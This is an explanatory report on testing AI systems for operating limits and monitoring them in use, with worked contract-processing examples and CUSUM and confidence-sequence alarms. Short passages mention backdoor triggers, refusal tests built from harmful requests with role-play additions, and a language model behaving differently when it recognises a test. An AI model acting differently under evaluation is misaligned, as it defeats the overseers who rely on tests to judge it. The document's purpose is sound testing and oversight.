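| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025; main fix on 4 September | Worse answers from servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
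| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | No figure given |
| New code exposed a compiler bug | Late August to 12 September 2025 | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5; suspected for two other models |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | Most users kept the new default |
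| Bug in clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Worse coding | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

In the 2025 series, the routing error affected a far larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others. Users with persistent problems and users with none both described the service accurately, but to Anthropic their contradictory reports looked like random inconsistency, with different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not at first connect them with a routine change made that day to how the company spread requests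 across servers.

A small fault in a large service is also hard to find by testing. Suppose a system normally succeeds on 90% of tasks, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall success falls by 0.24 percentage points. Detecting that drop by comparing average scores from before and after the fault began would take about 190,000 test tasks in each period. If 16% of requests were misrouted, the drop would be 4.8 points, and about 500 tasks in each period would be enough.

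Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so they did not always lower its final score. Privacy controls also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which users had encountered the bugs. Afterwards, the company developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, began running evaluations continuously on the live service, and added a check for unexpected characters. It also replaced the fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens with an exact one.

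In 2026 the three changes again affected different users at different times, and Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems they reported. It has not said how many users were affected. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

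The instruction to write less also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only during the investigation, when it ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) to measure the effect of each. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also releases changes that might reduce the model's intelligence gradually, after a waiting period, and has more employees use the public version.

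Lowering the reasoning effort was a different kind of mistake, because Anthropic's tests had shown that it made results slightly worse and answers much faster. The company judged the loss acceptable, but many users did not. More precise measurement would not have settled the disagreement, which was about how good the results needed to be.

Some users kept records detailed enough to test their impressions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude used to research before editing code but had begun to edit first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic found. The audit measured how the model worked and found a change that did not show up in Anthropic's own pass rates.

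All six were faults rather than operating limits. The reasoning bug could easily have been mistaken for a limit. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a user might have concluded that Claude could not handle long breaks. Running the same session on the version from before 26 March would have shown that it could.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, found no single large fault. The Codex team found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions. Users were also running more sessions long enough for the system to replace the conversation with a summary, and accuracy fell as the number of summaries in a session rose. The team removed the older hardware, prepared a fix for the bug and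 improved the summaries. Because long conversations remained less accurate, it also added a warning that advises users to start a new one.

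## Searching for limits across many conditions before release

The contract company found its 60-page limit by varying only length, but accuracy may also depend on scan quality, the number of amendments, the language and the type of supplier. Testing all five conditions, including length, at four levels each would produce 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Showing 95% accuracy with 95% confidence takes at least 59 tests per combination, or 60,416 contracts. A sixth condition with four levels would raise the total to 241,664.

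Varying one condition at a time takes far fewer tests. The company would test a standard contract and then change each condition in turn, for a total of 16 settings and 944 tests. That leaves 1,008 combinations untested, and the system may fail on some of them even if it passes with each change alone. Suppose the system is right on 97% of standard contracts, and its accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points if the scan is poor and by another 1.5 if the contract has three amendments. Either change alone lowers accuracy to 95.5%, and both together lower it to 94%.

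Conditions can also interact, so that their joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate ones. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, a preprint from the company that makes the testing software of that name, simulated a robot arm moving objects of different mass and surface friction. The arm's success rate crosses 50% at a friction of

μ\*(*m*) = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*),

where *m* is the mass in kilograms. A 0.1 kg object needs a friction of about 0.43, and a 1 kg object needs 0.82. (Kim's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object, which does not match the formula.) Kim also looked at each condition separately and suggested using the arm only for objects with friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. But for an object just inside both limits, the fitted model predicts success only about one time in three, averaged over the other conditions.

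Not all conditions interact. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, found that moving a robot's camera and changing its table height together reduced performance by about the sum of their separate effects. If that pattern held for the contract company, it could predict the results for all 1,024 combinations from its 16 settings, but it would have to test some of the combinations to find out whether it did.

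### Level-set estimation

Level-set estimation saves tests by concentrating them where the outcome is in doubt. It works in four steps:

1. Test a small number of combinations spread over the whole range.
2. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar combinations give similar results. For every combination, tested or not, the model gives a predicted accuracy and a standard deviation that expresses its uncertainty.
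3. Draw an interval around each prediction, for example two standard deviations either way. A combination passes if its whole interval is above the required level and fails if the whole interval is below. The rest are undecided.
4. Test the combination about which the model is least sure, refit the model and repeat until nothing is undecided or the budget runs out.

*Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) measures how sure the model is by

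*C* = | P( *f* > *h* ) − P( *f* < *h* ) |,

where *f* is the true accuracy and *h* the required level. *C* is 0 when the two sides are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain. The table shows some hypothetical predictions for the contract system, with *h* at 95%.

| Contracts | Predicted accuracy | Standard deviation | Interval | Result | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pages, clean scan | 98% | 1 point | 96–100% | Pass | 1.00 |
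| 60 pages, clean scan | 95.5% | 1 point | 93.5–97.5% | Undecided | 0.38 |
| 60 pages, poor scan | 91% | 3 points | 85–97% | Undecided | 0.82 |
| 120 pages, poor scan | 80% | 4 points | 72–88% | Fail | 1.00 |

The company should test more clean 60-page contracts next. If it instead chose the condition with the largest standard deviation, it would test the 120-page contracts, on which the system has already clearly failed.

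This rule can fail to reach a decision. If the true accuracy on clean 60-page contracts is almost exactly 95%, *C* stays near zero however many of them the company tests. *Active learning for level set estimation under input uncertainty and its extensions* (2019) lets a combination pass once the bottom of its interval is within a small tolerance of the required level. With a tolerance of one point, the company might accept contracts on which the system is right only 94% of the time, so to be safe it could set *h* at 96%.

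The method is also less suited to sudden drops. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes Gaussian processes as a tool for measuring quantities that change continuously, and a model's accuracy does not change continuously if it halves when one example is added to the prompt. Adding conditions also makes the search harder because the volume to search grows exponentially. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions* (Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by finding regions near the threshold and refining the search inside them.

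Liao and colleagues measured how many trials this kind of model can save on a real robot. They had a robot arm do three tasks, such as putting a block in a pot, while they varied the object's position, the table height and the camera position. They first ran all 2,331 possible settings, at about a minute each, to have actual results to check predictions against. Then they replayed the results as if they could run only 100 trials per task, with the first 30 chosen at random and the rest chosen by a model. Choosing trials this way typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. They aimed to predict performance across all settings, so the experiment does not show how many trials a search would save if it only looked for where performance meets a required level.

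A related search for language models looks for prompts that a model passes about half the time. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, combine basic requests with additions that make them harder, such as a role-play frame or a length limit. For tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, they have 875 requests and 397 additions. Choosing three additions at a time gives about 10 million sets for each request. Their program scores each prompt by

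*r* = 1 − 2 | *p̂* − 0.5 |,

where *p̂* is the measured pass rate, and then favours requests and additions that have scored well. The finance department needs the 95% boundary instead. Replacing 0.5 in the formula would move the target, at the cost of many more runs per prompt, because it takes far more runs to tell 95% from 90% than to tell 50% from 90%.

### Boundary search

Boundary search looks for pairs of nearly identical inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, call the set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. A tester can look at the pairs and judge whether the system ought to handle the failing inputs.

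Their tool, DeepJanus, starts with inputs that the system gets right. It pairs each input with a slightly changed copy, then keeps changing the pairs by evolutionary search, which retains the best pairs in each round. For a simulated car that has to stay in its lane, the inputs are roads, and the score for a road is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays 1.5 metres scores 0.5, and one that strays 2.2 metres scores −0.2. The product of a pair's two scores is negative only if the car stays in its lane on one road and leaves it on the other. The search favours low products, small differences within a pair, and pairs unlike those already found. Without the preference for unlike pairs, it tended to explore only a tiny part of the frontier.

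Riccio and Tonella compared a well-trained car with one trained on a single type of road. Of the 142 failing roads they found for the well-trained car, only one met American guidelines on how sharply a road may curve, and it barely did. For the poorly trained car, 56 of 229 met them. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, the better of two classifiers was right on 99.11% of ordinary test images but still failed on many digits that people could read. People correctly read 69 of the 90 images sampled from the failing side of its frontier.

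For AI agents that serve customers, many boundaries come from company policy. A bank's agent, for example, may have to see two proofs of identity before it changes an account, so it should make the change for a customer who provides both and refuse if one is missing. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests both sides of such rules without access to the policy. Its method first holds 24 exploratory conversations with the agent and extracts the rules the agent states in its replies. It then combines each rule with an instruction for changing a test, such as "omit one required input". In one experiment, 126 rules and 91 instructions made 11,466 pairs, but the budget allowed only 400 attempts. The program chose rules unlike those it had already used and instructions that had previously produced usable tests.

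Across four types of customer service, 62.7% to 83.3% of the tests were valid and checked behaviour that the agent's own policy, tools or documents required. To see whether the tests could catch mistakes, Lin and colleagues made eight copies each of an airline agent and a retail agent, changing one policy rule in each copy. The tests caught all eight airline changes and four of the retail changes. An earlier method caught five airline changes and two retail changes, but with fewer than a third as many tests. In 1,176 tests of the unaltered agents, an expert confirmed 12 failures, nine of them in retail.

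The method assumes that the agent usually follows its policy. If an agent consistently misstates a rule, the program will record the mistake as the expected behaviour, and an agent that repeats it will pass. A company with a written policy can avoid this by checking the extracted rules against it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Some failures occur only after a sequence of unlucky events, which random testing may never produce. Adaptive stress testing uses optimisation or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a numerical reward) to find the most likely sequence that ends in failure. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck, in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck.

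At each moment, a second AI system, the adversary, adds an error to the truck's estimate of where the other vehicle is. The adversary's reward for each error *a* is log *p*(*a*), where *p*(*a*) is how probable the error is under an assumed noise model, so unlikely errors cost more. If the run ends without a collision, there is a further penalty of

−α − *c* × *d*,

where *d* is the closest distance between the vehicles. With the values Warner and colleagues chose, α = 5,000 and *c* = 1,000, a miss by 2 metres costs 7,000 and a miss by half a metre costs 5,500. This steers the adversary towards near misses and then collisions. Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, the best total reward belongs to the most probable sequence of errors that causes a crash.

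| Method | Simulated runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300, after 1,000 training runs | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300, after 1,000 training runs | 3.1% |

The third method trains a generator of error sequences, keeps the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrains on them and repeats. It found far fewer collisions, but they were more probable and more varied. The adaptive stress tests mostly found versions of the same failure, a common problem called mode collapse. Of the nine collisions from the diffusion method, Warner and colleagues classed four as physically unavoidable and five as failures of the truck's planning software. They then grouped the failures from adaptive stress testing into three typical error patterns, which an engineer can investigate more easily than hundreds of separate crashes.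 Replaying these patterns caused collisions again.

### Safety envelope testing

The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes a broader procedure that could use any of these searches. Testers write down the operating domain, create cases near and beyond its edges, and measure how performance falls as conditions get harder. They then set the limit with a safety margin. The contract company, which plans to stop at 60 pages, would also test 70-page and 80-page contracts to see how large that margin should be. The institute warns that the results may not hold in situations unlike those tested, and that choosing the threshold takes expert judgment about acceptable risk.

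The UK government's website carries a commercial example, Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*. Advai, which makes stress-testing tools, looks for natural weaknesses that a person might predict, such as trouble with foggy or rotated images, and adversarial ones, where a tiny, unexpected change causes failure. It uses the points of failure to set operating limits. Advai wrote the account itself and does not name a client or report error rates or the number of tests, so readers cannot judge how well the limits worked. It calls adversarial testing the "gold standard" but acknowledges that it is not exhaustive. The point where an attacker can cause a failure also differs from the point where ordinary accuracy drops below a required level, so a company that needs to know the latter would have to measure it separately.

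### What a search can miss

A search covers only the conditions that someone chose to vary. Warner and colleagues varied the perceived position of one vehicle, so their results don't cover ice or a burst tyre. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that nobody can list every driving situation. Some conditions are also hidden on purpose. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with training data so that a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret trigger. Testing every trigger is infeasible, so the report recommends monitoring the system in use as well. Adding a random sample of real cases to a search helps with accidental omissions, because conditions that nobody thought to name appear in the sample about as often as they do in use.

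A simulator can also differ from the world, or from another simulator. Kim trained a robot-control model from Nvidia that succeeded 97.65% of the time in one simulator and failed all 68 scenarios in another. Kim takes this as evidence that benchmark scores do not predict readiness for industrial work. However, the objects, cameras and layouts differed as well as the physics, and all seven learned models Kim tried scored zero, even in the easiest scenarios. The way Kim connected the models to the simulator may have been at fault, although a conventional program succeeded in all 68. Either way, a limit found in simulation needs some confirmation on real equipment, which Warner and colleagues have not yet reported for the truck.

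The worst cases reveal little about how often a system fails. The adversary made the truck crash in 94.6% of runs, but random errors from the same noise model caused no crashes in 2,000 runs, so the crash rate under random errors is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly edits prompts until models make more serious factual errors. It likewise cautions that its results measure vulnerability under pressure, not how common such errors are in real use.

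Testers can partly correct for this if they know how much the search favoured hard cases. Suppose the contract company tests 100 badly scanned contracts and 100 others, and finds 30 errors in the first group and three in the second. The raw error rate is 16.5%. If only 5% of its real contracts are badly scanned, the expected rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 3% = 4.35%, which is within the permitted 5%. The correction depends on an accurate figure for the share of badly scanned contracts, and it cannot account for failures the search never found.

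Finally, a language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Search makes recognition more likely because it tends to produce strange inputs, such as a customer who asks about the same refund rule in many different ways. Tests are harder to recognise if they use real past cases with only small changes. The company can also compare test results with results from live work. If the system is right on 98% of test contracts but only 93% of live ones with the same length and scan quality, the company should not base a limit on the test, whatever the reason for the gap.

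## Detecting a rise in errors when outcomes are known

Once the contract system is in use, its error rate can rise because of a fault or because the work has changed. If the company learns the correct payment term for at least some contracts, it can count the errors and raise an alarm when they become too frequent. A more sensitive alarm lets fewer wrong terms through before it goes off, but it also goes off more often when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of cases between a real rise in errors and the alarm.

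An ordinary statistical test is a poor alarm because false alarms add up when the company repeats it every day. Pooling all the results so far does not solve this, because chance alone will eventually push the average more than any fixed number of standard errors from its true value. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated up to 1,000 results whose true average never changed. An ordinary test set to a 10% false-alarm rate stayed within that rate when they ran it once, but quickly exceeded it when they ran it repeatedly as results accumulated.

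### The CUSUM chart

The Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a better alarm in 1954. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total that errors raise and successes lower. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives the version that hospitals can use for outcomes that are either good or bad:

*Sₙ* = max(0, *Sₙ*₋₁ + *Wₙ*).

Here *Wₙ* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the latest result is at a raised error rate than at the normal one. Suppose the normal rate on short contracts is 3% and the company tunes the chart to detect a rise to 10%. Each error then adds ln(0.10/0.03), or about 1.20, to the total, and each success adds ln(0.90/0.97), or about −0.075. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of successes cannot push it low enough to hide a later problem.

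The company raises an alarm when the total reaches 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. This guarantees an average of at least 1,000 contracts between false alarms. The actual average for this chart is about 40,000 contracts, or nearly four years at 200 a week. At a 10% error rate, the total rises by about 0.053 per contract, so it needs roughly 130 contracts to reach 6.9. The resets at zero shorten the average delay slightly, to about 120 contracts, or three working days.

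The same chart is very slow to detect a 6% error rate, even though this exceeds the 5% the finance department accepts. Sixteen successes cancel one error, so when about one contract in 17 is wrong, the total has no tendency to rise or fall. At 6%, the total reaches 6.9 only when errors cluster by chance, which takes about 550 contracts on average.

The company could instead tune the chart to 6% and lower the alarm threshold to about 5.75, which keeps false alarms equally rare.

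| True error rate | Average contracts to alarm, tuned to 10% | Average contracts to alarm, tuned to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (false alarm) | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 6% | 550 | 410 |
| 10% | 120 | 140 |

The second chart seems the better choice here because it detects a 10% error rate almost as quickly as the first. It still takes two weeks to detect a 6% error rate, and no threshold makes a small rise easy to detect. Adding 2.3 to the first chart's threshold would make false alarms about ten times rarer, but it would delay detection by about 43 contracts at a 10% error rate and by more than 300 at 6%.

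*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) points out that no method can beat certain lower bounds on detection delay, and that CUSUM approaches these bounds as false alarms become rarer, but only if the chart assumes the right probabilities. The paper measured delay within a single answer from a language model, as the number of tokens between the start of a fabricated passage and the alarm. A CUSUM that assumed bell-shaped distributions took 41 tokens, far above the lower bound, because the assumption did not fit the data.

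The contract chart needs only two error rates, but it assumes that errors are independent. Six errors in a row add 7.2, so one batch of six contracts on an unfamiliar template can set off the alarm by itself. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that monitors for language models should look for changes in how each result depends on earlier ones, but this dependence is harder to model. A simpler option is for the company to count each batch as one case.

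### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true error rate at one sample size, chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives a new interval after every case, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The company can therefore check the interval as often as it likes and stop at any time without losing that guarantee.

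Statisticians often construct these sequences by imagining a gambler who bets against a hypothesis. To test whether the error rate is at most 5%, the gambler starts with $1. Each error doubles the money, and each success multiplies it by 0.947. If the true rate is 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, however long the betting lasts. If the true rate is 10% from the start, the gambler reaches $20 after about 150 contracts on average. To get the confidence sequence, statisticians run such a bet against every possible error rate and keep the rates that the bets have not ruled out.

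Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to raise an alarm only when a change does harm. Before release, they calculate an upper bound *U* on the error rate in testing. In use, they update a lower bound *Lₜ* on the average error rate so far. They raise an alarm when

*Lₜ* > *U* + ε,

where ε is the increase that the user will tolerate. If tests show that the contract system's error rate is at most 4%, and the company tolerates one more percentage point, the alarm goes off once the lower bound exceeds 5%. The company could also compare the lower bound directly with its 5% requirement.

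In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model on clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerated rise in the error rate of ten percentage points. They repeated this 50 times for each kind of distortion. Shifting the digits sideways looked the least harmful to the human eye, but only this distortion consistently raised the error rate enough to set off an alarm. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs and gave them to a model that produced a set of possible labels for each one. The sets were supposed to include the right label 90% of the time, with a tolerated drop of five percentage points. Only the thickest fog consistently set off the alarm. A monitor that detected any change in the images would have raised alarms for harmless distortions too.

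However, averaging over the whole period of use delays the alarm. Suppose the contract system runs at 3% error for 1,000 contracts and then jumps to 10%. The average since launch does not pass 5% for another 400 contracts, so even a test that measured this average perfectly would raise an alarm later than the CUSUM chart. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy, which is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This replaces the guarantee that a false alarm will probably never happen with a guaranteed minimum average time between false alarms. CUSUM works in the same way, as if a new gambler started betting at each contract, and its total is the logarithm of the most successful gambler's winnings.

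### Conformal test martingales and WATCH

A conformal test martingale uses the same betting idea to detect any change in the data. It first gives each case a strangeness score, such as one minus the probability the contract system assigned to the correct term. It then calculates a *p*-value, the share of cases seen so far that are at least as strange as the new one. If nothing has changed, every *p*-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In a simple bet that new cases are becoming stranger, the gambler's money is multiplied by

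1 − (*p* − 0.5).

A *p*-value of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.48, a value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a value of 0.98 nearly halves it. Twelve cases in a row at 0.02 would turn $1 into more than $100. Without a real change, the chance of the money ever reaching $100 is at most 1%.

The method also raises alarms about harmless changes, such as a hospital's patients becoming younger and easier to diagnose. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this by running two martingales. One monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, the other starts giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, and raises an alarm only if the new cases are still unusual by comparison.

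Comparing the two results also suggests a cause. Both martingales might signal a change if the company bought a construction firm with unusually long contracts, but only the second would if a new law capped payment terms, because the contracts would look the same as before.

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on a survey of medical spending, with 3,000 new cases and a harmless change after the 500th. A standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms, while WATCH adapted to the change and raised none. On photographs, WATCH raised an alarm when 70% of the images had severe brightness changes, but not when 60% had moderate ones.

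They then measured how long the methods took to detect harmful changes, averaged over 200 runs. The table compares WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, first in versions with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and then in versions that restart and average at least 20,000 cases between false alarms.

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH, restarting | Podkopaev and Ramdas, restarting |
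|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast in the first comparison, but the restarting versions were nearly equal on two of the three datasets. Some of the remaining advantage probably comes from the scores, since WATCH uses how strange each case is, while the other method counts only whether the true value fell outside the predicted range. Prinster and colleagues later added an assumption missing from their main theorem, a gap they found while reviewing the theory with Claude Opus 5. They say the experiments are unaffected.

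WATCH is less suited to enforcing a required level of accuracy. If the share of long contracts doubled, overall accuracy would fall below 95%. But WATCH could adapt to the new mix, find no more errors than the old results predict for that mix, and raise no alarm. The company would still need a separate check against its 95% requirement.

### Late, missing and misleading outcomes

All these methods have to wait for correct answers. If suppliers take three months to complain about late payment, the company will process about 2,600 more short contracts before the first complaint arrives. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022) found a similar problem in monitoring hospitals' surgical implants. A chart that recorded whether each implant had failed within one year raised alarms about a year later than charts that counted each failure when it happened.

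Complaints are also a biased sample. A supplier may complain about being paid after 60 days instead of 30, but is less likely to object to being paid early. The company can avoid this bias by having a paralegal check a random sample.

Hospitals face the same choice when AI reports X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that this removes the usual audits of disagreements between readers, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. It describes reports of harm as too rare to rely on. If the AI is wrong about one in 200 of these X-rays, a radiologist who re-reads 20 a day would find about one mistake every two weeks.

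*State of the AI*, by a Mayo Clinic team that has put 17 radiology algorithms into practice, reports that published experience of monitoring medical AI in use is still limited. In one trial, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, researchers used CUSUM charts to track how often chest X-ray software reported a finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex. The charts did not track how often the software was wrong, so an alarm could mean only that more patients were ill. The system kept raw data for only 30 days, so the researchers could not re-analyse one of the sites. A hospital that deletes data this quickly also can't check predictions whose outcomes take longer to arrive.

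Mistakes in the labels cause false alarms because they make the system seem to make more errors than it does. If the lawyer who checks the terms is wrong 2% of the time, the chart tuned to 10% will raise a false alarm roughly once every 1,400 contracts instead of once every 40,000. To prevent this, the company should estimate the normal error rate using the same people who will check the live contracts.

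A system's advice can also change the outcomes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk, and doctors respond with follow-up care that halves the risk. About 20 patients then return instead of 40, so the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the doctors later stopped trusting the model and gave less follow-up care, its predictions would seem more accurate.

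One solution is to monitor only patients who receive standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a CUSUM can still work on these patients if doctors' treatment choices depend only on recorded characteristics, or if the bias from those choices stays constant. The CUSUM works poorly when doctors give the extra care to nearly everyone in the group for whom the model has become inaccurate. Withholding the extra care from randomly chosen patients would provide the missing outcomes, but a hospital would need a strong ethical justification.

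### The cost of checking a sample

Having a paralegal read all 200 short contracts each week would cost $3,000 at $15 each, and would largely defeat the purpose of the system. Reading a random 10% costs $300 a week. But if the error rate rises to 10%, the chart needs about 120 checked contracts to detect it, which takes six weeks at 20 a week. In that time, the system processes 1,200 contracts and gets about 84 more wrong than usual, costing $33,600 at $400 each. Reading 20% would halve that loss but double the weekly cost of checking. If the error rate rises like this once a year, the total cost of checking and extra errors is lowest when the paralegal reads about 15%, or 30 contracts a week. This ignores the errors that the paralegal corrects along the way.

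The company can check fewer contracts by choosing ones that are more likely to be informative, as long as it corrects for the choice. If the paralegal reads half the contracts with poor scans and a tenth of the rest, each error should count twice in the first group and ten times in the second. Gao, Hu and colleagues used language models to choose which cases people should label in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). On ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers, they needed about 870 human labels to get a confidence sequence 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best earlier method. The company would need a much narrower interval to tell 3% from 5%.

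Skipping cases that an AI grader is confident about is risky. If the paralegal reads only one in 100 of them, one unexpected error counts as 100, so a gambler has to place very small bets to avoid losing everything. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) found in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* that the usual way of choosing cases needed more labels as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their method is more likely to check a case when its outcome could fall far below the grader's prediction, even if that is unlikely.

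Comparing two versions of a system can take far fewer labels, because people can skip the cases on which the versions agree. When the company compared its update with the old version on 1,000 contracts, a paralegal had to read between 20 and 46 of them, depending on how often the versions gave the same wrong answer. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, replayed more than 14,000 such comparisons. Of the harmless updates, 56% needed no labels, because the versions disagreed too rarely for the update to do much damage. Where labels were necessary, the median was 327, compared with 2,906 when cases were chosen at random. Comparing versions does not help when the system stays the same and the work changes.

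In that case, an AI grader can check every contract while a person checks a sample to correct the grader's bias. Suppose the grader marks 6% of all contracts as wrong. In the sample that the paralegal also reads, the grader marks 6% as wrong but the paralegal finds only 4%, so the company subtracts two percentage points from the overall figure. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested this method on a small language model that answered questions. At each step, they had one human label and 15 unlabelled answers. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, while one using only human labels did so at step 530. With a better grader, the alarm came at about step 450.

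Checking continuously can matter more than the choice of statistics. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied providers that run the same open models for customers. The accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B on mathematics ranged from 40% to 75% across providers. In simulations where a good provider became worse, a customer who retested all providers every 400 rounds sent 14.3% of queries to one below the required quality, compared with under 1% for a customer who monitored continuously.

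He and colleagues also tested what happens when the grader is wrong. Random mistakes in 20% of the grader's judgments led their program to send at least 95% of queries to a trusted but expensive provider. A grader that consistently overrated a weak provider was more dangerous, because the program then sent that provider many more queries. Checking a small share of answers against the truth greatly reduced this problem. They also ran the program on live services for 36 hours, but no provider became worse in that time, so the run did not test detection.

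## Detecting departure from tested conditions when outcomes are unknown

Checking contracts costs money and suppliers' complaints take months to arrive, but the company has each contract and the system's answer as soon as the system responds. It can use these to tell whether its contracts have changed since testing, but to tell whether the system is wrong more often, it must also assume something about how the world has changed.

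### Scores for single cases

An out-of-distribution score measures how unlike the old data a single case is. Some scores estimate how probable the input would have been in the old data, some use the model's own confidence, and some measure distance. The Mahalanobis distance allows for features that usually rise together. For two features with correlation ρ, measured as *z*₁ and *z*₂ standard deviations from their averages, it is

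*d* = √( (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − ρ²) ).

Suppose longer contracts usually have more amendments, with a correlation of 0.8. A contract 1.5 standard deviations above average in both length and number of amendments has a distance of 1.6. A contract 1.5 standard deviations below average in length and 1.5 above in number of amendments has a distance of 4.7, although neither value is unusual by itself.

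The company then needs a threshold for the score. If 1% of ordinary contracts exceed it, the company will get about two false alarms among each week's 200 contracts. Even a correct alarm means only that a contract is unusual, and an oddly formatted contract may still have a clear payment clause. Scores based on confidence can also become less reliable on unfamiliar data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) cites a large comparison in which every method of estimating a model's uncertainty became less accurate as the data moved further from the training data.

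### Comparing batches

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could have come from the same source. It can detect a change that no single case reveals, such as a gradual increase in long contracts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions. If 90% of the test contracts had at most 60 pages and only 70% of this month's do, the largest gap is at least 0.20. With 200 contracts in each batch, a gap above about 0.14 is significant at the 5% level. With 50 in each, the gap would have to exceed 0.27.

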